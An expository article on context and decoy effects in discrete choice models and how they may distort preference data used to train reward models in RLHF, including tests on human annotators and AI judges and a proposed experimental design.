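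IIA reduces the number of menus that have to be tested. If a person chooses a, b and c from the full menu with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the odds of a against b must also be 8 to 1 when only those two are available, so nobody has to test that pair. But IIA also prevents the model from fitting choices in which a decoy changes the odds between the target and the competitor.

To allow for such changes, researchers add terms for the other options on the menu:

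u(j | S) = v(j) + Σ e(j,k) + Σ e(j,k,l) + …

Here v(j) is the base utility of j, and e(j,k) is the effect of k on j when both are on the menu. The additional effect on j when k and l are both present is e(j,k,l), and the sums run over all the other options on the menu. Richard Batsell and John Polking introduced an expansion of this kind in 1985. With all its terms, it can reproduce any choice probabilities, but it has 4,097 free parameters for ten options, compared with 9 for the logit model.

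*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) keeps only the base utilities and the effects of single options, which leaves 89 free parameters for ten options. In this model, adding z to the pair {x,y} multiplies the odds of choosing x over y by exp(e(x,z) − e(y,z)). A decoy z therefore favours the target x if its effect on x is greater than its effect on the competitor y. For large catalogues, a low-rank version describes each option by two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it affects them.

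### Which menus the researcher needs

Seshadri and colleagues remove the base utilities from the final version of this model by subtracting v(k) from the effect that k has on every other option. This does not change any choice probability, and it leaves one number for each ordered pair of options. They prove that choice probabilities determine these numbers, up to a constant added to all of them, if the data include all menus of one size and all menus of another, unless one size is two options and the other is the full set. With ten options, the 165 menus of two or three options are enough.

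Menus of a single size are never enough to tell whether an option is popular or makes the other options less attractive. Suppose every menu has three options. If a researcher adds 2 to the utility of option b wherever it appears, and also adds 2 to b's effect on each of the others, every utility on a menu containing b rises by 2, so the predictions stay the same.

The condition about two menu sizes is sufficient but not necessary. With only three options, the choice shares on the three pairs and the full menu determine all five free parameters. Those parameters can also reproduce any shares on these menus, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen, so no choices among three options could refute the model.

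Seshadri and colleagues used the model to test IIA on surveys of how people travelled around San Francisco, covering 5,029 trips to work and 3,157 shopping trips. They rejected IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. But a group of consistent people with different tastes can also violate IIA. Someone's menu may also depend on who they are, since a person without a car can't choose to drive alone.

Later results on the same surveys show how much differences in taste could explain. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Consideration Circuits*, compared models by their loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A lower loss is better. For shopping trips, the loss was 1.589 for the logit model, 1.567 for a mixture of logit models and 1.565 for the low-rank model of Seshadri and colleagues. The mixture allows for differences in taste but not for effects between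 options. It achieved about nine tenths of the low-rank model's improvement over the logit model for shopping trips, but only about two fifths for trips to work.

Seshadri and colleagues also studied a task in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The choice depends on the whole menu, since a beach stands out when the other two photographs show mountains. The low-rank model predicted these choices much better than the logit model or a mixture of logit models. But because every menu had three photographs, the choices did not determine the model's parameters, so the researchers added a penalty that favoured small values.

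### DeepHalo

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to estimate effects that involve several other options at once. The network can work from the options' attributes, so it can make predictions about products missing from the training data.

The network first converts each option's attributes into a list of numbers in the same way. It then averages these lists over the menu and reduces the average to a short summary. It updates each option by multiplying the numbers in the summary by quantities calculated from that option's original list, then adding the result to the option's current list. Finally, a weighted sum turns each list into a utility, and the logit formula converts the utilities into choice probabilities.

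One update lets each other option affect j separately. A second update uses a summary of lists that already reflect the rest of the menu, so it can also represent the joint effect of two other options. Each further update increases by one the size of the largest group whose joint effect the network can represent. The researcher can therefore limit how complex the effects are by limiting the number of updates. A faster version squares the numbers at each step, which roughly doubles the size of the largest group.

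Zhang and colleagues tested the network on 81,086 journeys in London, where people walked, cycled, drove or took public transport, and on 275,609 hotel searches on Expedia with up to 38 hotels each. The table shows how often people chose the option with the highest predicted probability, averaged over five runs. TCNet is a rival neural network.

| Model | Other options affect utility | London journeys | Expedia hotels |
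|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | No | 64.4% | 22.1% |
| Neural network for each option separately | No | 73.7% | 23.0% |
| TCNet | Yes | 74.7% | 24.2% |
| DeepHalo | Yes | 75.5% | 24.4% |

DeepHalo was the most accurate on both datasets, but its lead over TCNet was small. For the London journeys, a network that scores each option separately achieved 9 of the 11 points of DeepHalo's advantage over the logit model, so most of that advantage does not come from effects between options.

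DeepHalo also had the lowest loss on the San Francisco surveys. For shopping trips, Zhang and colleagues report a loss of 1.526, compared with 1.726 for their logit model. Xiao and Jia's logit model had a loss of only 1.589 on the same survey. The two groups may have divided the data differently, but the gap between their logit results is large for such a simple model, and part of DeepHalo's apparent advantage may come from a poorly fitted logit model.

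### Newer comparisons

Xiao and Jia tested DeepHalo on hotel searches again, this time training the models on earlier searches and testing them on later ones. On Trivago data, DeepHalo had a loss of 2.414, close to the best result of 2.410 and well below the logit model's 2.640. On Expedia data, it did worse than the logit model, with an average loss of 2.959 compared with 2.657, and its results varied widely from run to run. They found that the Expedia data changed more over time than the Trivago data, which may explain the difference. Their logit model had only 8 parameters, so they probably used far fewer attributes than Zhang and colleagues, and the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

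Xiao and Jia's own model had the lowest loss on Expedia, at 2.598, with only 503 parameters. It combines several logit models, each with fixed tastes, and gives more weight to those whose likely choices have better attributes on average. In their decoy example, one logit model favours the competitor, another favours the target, and each product starts with a 50% share. The decoy then takes about 12% of the probability in the model that favours the competitor, which worsens the average attributes of that model's likely choices. The combined model therefore gives more weight to the other logit model, and the target's share rises to 60%. In this account, the decoy changes the weights on different tastes without changing any product's utility under a given taste.

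A model that can take the other options into account may not learn to do so. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that select tools and web page elements for AI agents. Adding a component that compared the candidates did not consistently improve on scoring each one separately.

### What DeepHalo reveals about effects

Zhang and colleagues argue that their network is easier to interpret than competing models because it separates simple effects from complex ones. They acknowledge that the individual terms are not identifiable from choice probabilities without further constraints. They instead estimate the relative context effect, which measures how other options change the difference in utility between two options.

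Invented market shares for soft drinks illustrate this. Coke and 7-Up each have 50% when they are the only options. When Pepsi joins them, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%. The relative effect of Pepsi on Coke and 7-Up is the change in the logarithm of their odds, from ln(1) = 0 to ln(1/50) = −3.9. This calculation requires only the shares. The network is useful when the data are noisy or some menus are missing, but its estimates for missing menus depend on its design.

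Zhang and colleagues go further when they compare two drinks with no others present. They find that Pepsi has the higher value and conclude that it is inherently preferred to Coke, regardless of context. But their formula for this value is

(v(Pepsi) + e(Pepsi,Coke)) − (v(Coke) + e(Coke,Pepsi)),

which is just the logarithm of the odds in the pair, ln(98/2) = 3.9. It includes the effects that Pepsi and Coke have on each other. In their data, Pepsi and Coke each split the market evenly with 7-Up, so the two colas could also have equal base utilities, with Pepsi reducing the utility of Coke whenever both are on sale.

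### Why choices do not determine the base ranking

The ambiguity about Pepsi and Coke affects every model of this form. Take any number a(k) for each option k. Add a(j) to the base utility of each option j, and add a(k) to the effect that k has on every other option. On a menu S, the utility of j changes by

a(j) + the sum of a(k) over the other options in S = the sum of a(k) over all options in S.

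This total is the same for every option on the menu. The logit formula depends only on differences in utility, so no choice probability changes on any menu. The higher-order terms stay as they were.

Since the numbers a(k) are arbitrary, a researcher can give the options any base utilities, and therefore any ranking, without changing the fit. Collecting more choices or adding more menus would not reveal which ranking is right. Seshadri and colleagues' final model is the case where a(k) = −v(k), which makes every base utility zero.

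An option's base utility is the utility it would have if it were the only one on the menu. A person who is offered a single option and cannot decline it will always take it, whatever its utility. DeepHalo can calculate a utility for such a menu, but nobody can check that number against observed choices. Two networks could make identical predictions on every menu and still rank the options differently by base utility.

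The direction of an effect is equally arbitrary, because choices show only how the decoy changes the difference in utility between the target and the competitor. Zhang and colleagues describe the attraction effect as a positive effect of the decoy on the target. With a different value of a(decoy), the same effect can be described as no effect on the target and a negative effect on the competitor.

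### Assumptions that would fix the ranking

A researcher could assume that two options offered on their own affect each other's utility equally, so the effects cancel. The difference between their base utilities is then the logarithm of their odds in the pair. The theory of Ok, Ortoleva and Riella similarly treats choices from pairs as free of reference effects. In the logit setting, the assumption also implies that odds multiply. If x is chosen twice as often as y when the two are paired, and y three times as often as z, then x must be chosen six times as often as z. The soft drinks violate this rule, because both colas tie with 7-Up in pairs but Pepsi beats Coke by 49 to 1.

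Another possible assumption is that the effects each option has on the others average to zero. Seshadri and colleagues use this assumption to make the terms in the full expansion unique. With the invented shares below, it gives a different ranking from the assumption about pairs.

| Menu | Target x | Competitor y | Decoy z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 55% | 45% | – |
| x, z | 94% | – | 6% |
| y, z | – | 93% | 7% |
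| x, y, z | 72% | 26% | 2% |

Both of the following sets of utilities produce these shares.

| | No effects within pairs | Effects average to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Base utility of x | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Base utility of y | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Base utility of z | 0 | 0.4 |
| Effects of x | None | None |
| Effects of y | −0.8 on z | +0.4 on x, −0.4 on z |
| Effects of z | −0.8 on y | +0.4 on x, −0.4 on y |

On the full menu, the utilities are 2.8, 1.8 and −0.8 under the assumption about pairs, and 3.6, 2.6 and 0 under the assumption about averages. Each utility is 0.8 higher in the second set, so the shares are the same. Setting a(x) = 0 and a(y) = a(z) = 0.4 turns the first set into the second.

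The target ranks first under the assumption about pairs, but the competitor ranks first under the assumption about averages, even though the target is the most popular option on every menu that includes it. The averages also depend on which products the researcher includes, so adding a fourth product to the data could change the base ranking of x and y even if the shares on these four menus stayed the same.

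In the four-menu example, the averaging assumption also happens to favour the competitor. If a buyer makes each of the four choices 90% of the time and otherwise picks each of the other options equally often, the base ranking is y, x, z.

A model can also assume that context effects depend only on the options' attributes. In *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson and Benson (2020) let a menu's average attributes change how much a person cares about each attribute. The weights are θ + Am, where θ contains the base weights, m lists the menu's average attributes, and A contains the effects of those averages on the weights. An option's utility is the sum of its attributes multiplied by these weights.

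If the menus and options are varied enough, this model does not allow arbitrary numbers a(k). Tomlinson and Benson give an exact condition under which the choices determine θ and A. With two attributes, the model has six parameters. The three beers in the four-menu example give at most five independent comparisons, so a researcher would need more options.

Even then, θ gives the weights only for menus on which every attribute averages zero, and the researcher decides where zero lies. In one of Tomlinson and Benson's examples, people care more about wine and less about speed when the restaurants on the menu are expensive. If zero is the middle price, the weights in θ are −1 for price, 1 for speed and 1 for wine. Burger Express, with attributes of −1, 2 and −1, then has a utility of 2, and Steak Deluxe, with 1, 0 and 1, has a utility of 0. If zero is instead the price of the expensive restaurants,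 the weights in θ become −1, 0 and 2, and Steak Deluxe's utility is 2 higher than Burger Express's. Both versions predict the same choices from every menu.

The estimated effects may also have other causes. Tomlinson and Benson find that people pick more expensive hotels when the hotels on their menu have more stars, but they describe their findings as correlational. Someone who already wants a luxurious hotel may search in a way that brings up hotels with more stars.

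Some datasets record when people choose nothing. Zhang and colleagues, for example, include an option to leave in their hotel booking data. If the products on sale never change the utility of leaving, that utility is a fixed point, and a(k) must be zero for every product. The base utility of a hotel then follows from how often people book it when it is the only one available. But a fixed utility of leaving is also an assumption about effects between options, and it would fail if a poor selection of hotels made people more inclined to look elsewhere.

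## Annotators who choose from lists of AI responses

The usual method for training chatbots on people's preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also uses the logit model. Annotators read a prompt with two or more responses from language models and say which they prefer. Researchers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The responses an annotator sees are a menu, which can include a decoy.

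Suppose the prompt asks how a fixed-rate mortgage works. Response x gives a correct explanation in 80 words, and response y gives a more thorough one in 300. Response z takes 120 words and gets a detail wrong, so it is longer and less accurate than x, but still shorter than y. Sampling several responses from one model will sometimes produce a good short answer together with a worse version of it, even if nobody plants one.

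### Pairs, best of several and ranked lists

Annotators are normally shown responses in pairs, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors read two anonymous answers and vote for one or call a tie. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyse 135,634 of these votes, released as a dataset covering April to July 2025, in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They also use MultiPref, a 2025 dataset that pairs answers from six models in every combination. Two crowdworkers and two experts rate each of its 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale.

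Some annotators see longer lists. For PRISM, a dataset from 2024, 1,396 people wrote prompts, saw up to four answers at once and rated each from 1 to 100. The top-rated answer counts as the person's choice from the list. Annotators for InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, ranked four to nine responses at a time. For images, the 2023 dataset Pick-a-Pic records choices between two, while annotators for ImageReward, from the same year, ranked several.

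Ranking a list of responses takes less reading than comparing them in separate pairs. An annotator who ranks four responses reads four texts and orders all six pairs, whereas judging the six pairs separately would take 12 readings. With nine responses, ranking takes 9 readings instead of 72.

Researchers also use language models as judges in place of annotators. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) distinguishes judges that score one response at a time, compare two, or compare many. Because pairwise judgments can form cycles, the computation needed to sort texts by comparing pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, whereas judging a whole list at once takes computation proportional to its length.

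### From choices to scores

Write r(p,a) for the score of response a to prompt p. For pairs, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) set out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, training minimizes the average of

−ln σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected)), where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)).

Researchers call the logit model with two options the Bradley–Terry model. When an annotator picks the best of several responses, researchers can apply the logit formula to the full list. They can treat a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response from the full list, then the best of the rest, and so on. Or they can split the ranking into pairs and treat each pair as a separate comparison.

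All of these methods assume IIA, because the score they give a response depends on the prompt and that response but not on the other responses on the screen. The odds of choosing x over y are therefore exp(r(p,x) − r(p,y)) on every list that contains both.

The assumption can be tested even with pairs alone, because scores that fit some pairs fix the odds for others. Bakshi and colleagues did this with 1.8 million older Arena votes. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against the same opponents imply only 60.3%. Between versions of a single model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. This may be because similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters can more easily see which is better.

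These results concern the size of a preference more than its direction, and correcting for them hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. Arena also scores a model across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores a response to one prompt, so the failure may not carry over to reward models. Bakshi and colleagues looked for it in people's comparisons of summaries, but their results were inconclusive.

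### An order that depends on the mix of lists

Suppose 100 annotators see only x and y, and 60 of them choose y. Another 100 see x, y and z; 55 choose x, 40 choose y and 5 choose z. The table shows what a reward model learns from different mixtures of these data.

| Data | Choices of x | Choices of y | Choices of z | Fitted chance that x beats y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs | 40 | 60 | – | 40.0% |
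| 100 triples | 55 | 40 | 5 | 57.9% |
| 100 pairs and 100 triples | 95 | 100 | 5 | 48.7% |
| 100 pairs and 200 triples | 150 | 140 | 10 | 51.7% |

The last column follows from the counts. The logit model fits best when the predicted number of choices of each response equals the observed number. Since x and y appear on the same lists, the fitted odds between them are the ratio of their totals. This puts y ahead when there are equal numbers of pairs and triples, and x ahead when there are twice as many triples. The order changes when triples make up more than four sevenths of the lists.

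If the mixture stays the same, more annotators would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The pooled model also describes neither kind of list well. With equal numbers of pairs and triples, it predicts that x wins 49% of pairs and 46% of triples, when the true figures are 40% and 55%.

If the annotators had ranked the triples and the researcher had split the rankings into pairs, the problem would be harder to notice. At least 55 of the 100 rankings would put x above y. Each of those would become a record that x beat y, identical to one from an annotator who saw only x and y. Without the original lists, the data would look like ordinary disagreement about x and y.

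The models in earlier sections differ on whether the pair or the triple is better evidence about x and y. The pooled order doesn't settle this, because that order depends on how many lists of each length the researcher collected.

### Consistent people who disagree

In the example, x's share rises from 40% to 55%, which violates regularity. If the two groups are alike, some annotators must therefore be inconsistent. But the learned order can depend on the mix of lists even when every annotator is consistent.

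Suppose that z is a good response that resembles y, and that 40% of annotators rank x first, 30% rank y first, and 30% rank z first, y second and x third. Of 100 annotators who see only x and y, 60 choose y and 40 choose x. Of 100 who see all three, 40 choose x, 30 choose y and 30 choose z. With equal numbers of pairs and triples, y leads x by 90 to 80. With three triples for every pair, x leads y by 160 to 150. No annotator has switched between x and y, and x's share is 40% on both lists.

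The two examples call for different remedies. In the first, some annotators contradict themselves, and the researcher needs a theory of why they do so before combining any choices. In the second, choices from the pair correctly show that most people prefer y to x, and the researcher only has to decide how to combine different tastes.

Pooling people's choices can change the learned order even if nobody sees three options together. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three people rank blue above red above green, and two rank red above green above blue. Blue beats red by three votes to two, so a reward model trained only on this pair scores blue higher. If everyone also compares both colours with green, red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all these comparisons puts red first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

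Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the scores with a voting rule called a maximal lottery. If one option beats every other by a majority, as blue does here, the rule selects it. The rule deals with disagreement between people, but it takes their pairwise preferences as given, so it can't correct a distortion in one person's preferences.

Longer lists help us learn how people disagree. Suppose people split evenly between any two of three responses, x, y and z. If tastes for the three are unrelated, each response gets a third of the choices from the full list. If the people who like x like z almost equally well, y gets half and the other two get about a quarter each. Pairwise choices are the same in both cases. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that pairwise choices cannot identify such correlations when utilities follow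 a joint normal distribution, but choices of the best of three can.

Their model, like other random utility models, obeys regularity, meaning that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. It therefore cannot reproduce a rise in x's share from 40% to 55% when the decoy is added, and an observer who fitted it to such data would mistake part of the decoy's effect for a correlation in tastes. Triples reveal how tastes are related, but they can also introduce decoy effects that pairs avoid.

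### How stable annotators' answers are

Decoys are one circumstance that can change an annotator's answer. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency more generally by comparing ratings that the same person gave to the same or very similar material. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

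Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the last case as a sign that the annotator had no real preference about such a routine greeting. Another possible explanation is that PRISM shows several answers at once, and a plain greeting may look better next to a garbled one than next to a friendlier one. The analysis shows that the ratings were unstable, but it doesn't test whether the other answers on the screen affected them, so the cause remains unclear.

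Inconsistent annotators can also change the overall result. In PluriHarms, a dataset from 2026, people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half had given ratings about 13 points lower on average. Part of that difference may arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Annotators rated each prompt separately, so the 18.6% is not evidence about decoys.

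In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected.

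The experiment shows that asking annotators to confirm or explain a choice is a poor check on it. If they often fail to notice that a choice has been reversed, they are unlikely to report that a third response swayed them. The experiment doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary, because the swap came afterward.

AI judges did better in some conditions. When their earlier reasoning was still in view, nine of fifteen models almost always corrected a false statement about what they had chosen. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false statements with its reasoning in view, but 51.7% when only its choice was in view.

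Wu also swapped labels in the training data of reward models. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so a routine check might miss errors on that scale. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores reversed 40% of this model's preferences, compared with 23% for the 30% with the widest gaps. Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts that decoys have most influence when two options are hard to compare. If that is right, decoys would cause errors mainly on the kind of pairs where wrong labels reversed the most preferences.

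### Tests with decoys

The closest test on human annotators predates today's chatbots and uses documents instead of AI responses. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) asked crowdworkers to rank three documents by relevance to a topic. Document A was relevant and B was not. The third was either C, which resembled B but matched the topic less well, or D, which resembled neither. Workers ranked B first 35% of the time when the third document was C and 12% when it was D.

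Eickhoff compared two triples and did not include A and B alone, so the result doesn't test regularity directly. But consistent workers could produce a rise of 23 points only if at least 23% of them had ranked D first when it was available, which seems unlikely for a document that wasn't relevant.

Eickhoff also trained search systems on the labels. For news articles, one system scored 0.26 on a standard measure of ranking quality when trained on labels from the three-document task, and 0.32 when trained on labels from an ordinary task. The ordinary task showed one document at a time and asked only whether it was relevant, so the difference in scores combines the effect of decoys with the effect of a different question.

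Knowledge of the topic may matter too. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) reports that search users who knew less about a topic tended to rate the target document as more useful. Annotators often judge AI responses on topics they don't know well.

Several studies have tested decoys on language models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the design of Huber and colleagues. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed an attraction effect when choosing between job candidates, although GPT-4 showed none in the first test with mechanical engineers. The effect was strongest when the decoy was plainly worse than the target on numerical attributes, and adding a candidate who was worse than both others made little difference. Both models are now old, and qualifications in a table are much easier to compare than two essays.

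A more recent test found a shift in the other direction. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of labels for a text. They started with the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a third label. When the third label was similar to the rival, it took probability from the rival and raised the odds of the correct label by about 10%. An attraction effect would have lowered those odds. But a decoy must also be worse than the option it resembles, and the added labels were only similar to the rival.

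Bakshi and colleagues studied a task closer to the annotator's. Eight language models answered 200 prompts, and four AI judges chose the best answer from lists of two or three. For two unrelated answers, A and B, the odds of the judges choosing B over A were about 10% higher when the third answer was a near-copy of A from a sibling model than when it was an unrelated answer of similar strength. The near-copy took votes from A, whereas a decoy would have helped A.

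Much of this effect may come from pooling different prompts. Sibling models tend to do well on the same prompts, so the pooled odds can shift even if the choices on each prompt satisfy IIA. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell from 0.10 to 0.03 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.09, and only two of the four judges showed a clear effect. In the human choices from PRISM, the shift was clear only for two versions of Claude. None of these near-copies was a deliberately inferior version of the answer it resembled.

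No known experiment has had the same annotators choose between two AI responses, first on their own and then with a worse version of one of them added. The consumer experiments are a rough guide at best, because reading a response is more like tasting a product, where the effect was rare, than like reading its price and rating. But Eickhoff's workers also had to read, and the third document seems to have had a large effect on them. All these tests of annotators and AI judges used text, so they provide no evidence about generated images.

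### What rankings and pairs leave out

Existing ranked lists cannot fill this gap on their own. Suppose an annotator ranks x above y above z. If we treat the ranking as a series of choices, then c(x,y,z) = x and c(y,z) = y. At each step, the researcher removes the response the annotator just chose. A choice reversal requires removing an unchosen response, so a single ranking can never show one.

The person in the four-menu example would rank the responses x, y, z, as would a consistent person with that ranking. The ranking gives no information about the menu {x,y}, from which this person would choose y, but splitting the ranking into pairs still records x as beating y. Rankings of longer lists cover an even smaller share of the possible menus. A ranking of nine responses provides 8 choices, out of 502 menus with at least two members.

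The instructions may also affect the ranking. Suppose the same person first discards the worst response, z, and then compares the other two without thinking about z again. They would choose y over x, which gives the ranking y, x, z. Choosing the best first gives x, y, z. A stored ranking doesn't show which procedure the annotator followed.

Detecting a WARP violation takes at least two rankings. Someone's choices violate WARP if they put x above y when z is on the list, but y above x when a different third response takes z's place. The two lists must share at least two responses, and the researcher must know that the same person ranked both.

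Annotators who compare two responses don't see a third, but one response can still affect how they see the other. In the constraint model of Kıbrıs and colleagues, the more noticeable option can make a better one seem unacceptable. In a pair of AI responses, the longer or first one might have this effect.

AI judges provide strong evidence that pairwise comparisons are not neutral. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave judges from four families of open-weight models the same pairs in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Random error alone could not produce this rate. If a judge chose a given response with probability q in either order, independently each time, its two verdicts would disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. The position of the responses must therefore have influenced the judges.

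Swapping the order of the responses reveals an effect of position but not of length or formatting, which move with the response. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone cannot separate a response's quality from a judge's preference for how it looks. Among the fifteen judges tested, the bias towards longer answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most advanced ones.

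### A way to collect the missing choices

A researcher could test whether decoys affect choices by giving each annotator several overlapping lists of responses to the same prompt. Let z be a worse version of response x, and z′ a worse version of response y.

| List | What the choice adds |
|---|---|
| x, y | The order without a third response |
| y, x | The effects of position and carelessness |
| x, y, z | The effect of a decoy for x |
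| x, y, z′ | The effect of a decoy for y |
| x, z | A check that the annotator finds z worse than x |
| y, z | A choice on which the models make different predictions |

The lists should come in random order, with other prompts in between, so that annotators are less likely to remember and repeat their answers. The researcher should also randomize positions within each triple. Each of the two main responses needs its own decoy, because a shift towards only one of them could have another cause. For example, a short third response might make people favour brevity, whichever response it resembles.

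Testing the same people with and without the decoy distinguishes decoy effects from disagreement between annotators. The researcher can count the switches in each direction and compare them with the switches between the two presentations of the plain pair. If the groups were separate, the figures in the pooling example could mean that anywhere from 15 to 55 of every 100 annotators switched from y to x, with others switching from x to y.

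A researcher does not need many annotators. Suppose that 12% switch to the target when the decoy appears and 7% switch away, roughly as the students retested by Huber and colleagues did. About 600 annotators who each see both the pair and the triple, making 1,200 choices in total, would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If separate groups saw the pair and the triple, and 50% and 55% respectively chose the target, the researcher would need about 3,100 annotators in total. Giving all six lists to 600 people produces 3,600 choices, less than 3% of the votes in Arena's 2025 release.

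This would measure an average over many prompts. Measuring the effect for every prompt would cost hundreds of times as much, so the full set of lists makes sense only for a sample. Each annotator would also have to read 14 responses instead of two, and someone would have to write convincing inferior versions. If the sample shows no effect, the researcher can keep using long lists for the other prompts to save reading time.

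For AI judges, the cost is hardly an obstacle. Rajput and colleagues spent $6.79 on more than 280,000 calls to the model across their four experiments, though full responses would cost more to process than short labels. They also tried to avoid the problem by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This almost eliminated the other options' influence, but the model picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

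None of this shows whether the choice from the pair or the triple is closer to what the annotator prefers. Giving annotators a known standard would partly solve this problem. In the experiments of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), subjects learned the true reward function before they stated any preferences. A researcher could similarly teach annotators a scoring rule, then compare how many mistakes they make with and without a decoy in the list. This would measure how decoys affect people who apply someone else's standard, but the effect may differ when people judge by their own tastes.

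The easiest precaution is to store the full list with every choice, along with the positions of the responses and an anonymous code for the annotator. This requires no extra annotation, and nobody can reconstruct the lists later if the dataset contains only winning and losing responses. In the pooling example, a researcher with this information could report that y leads among people who saw the pair and x leads among people who saw the triple.
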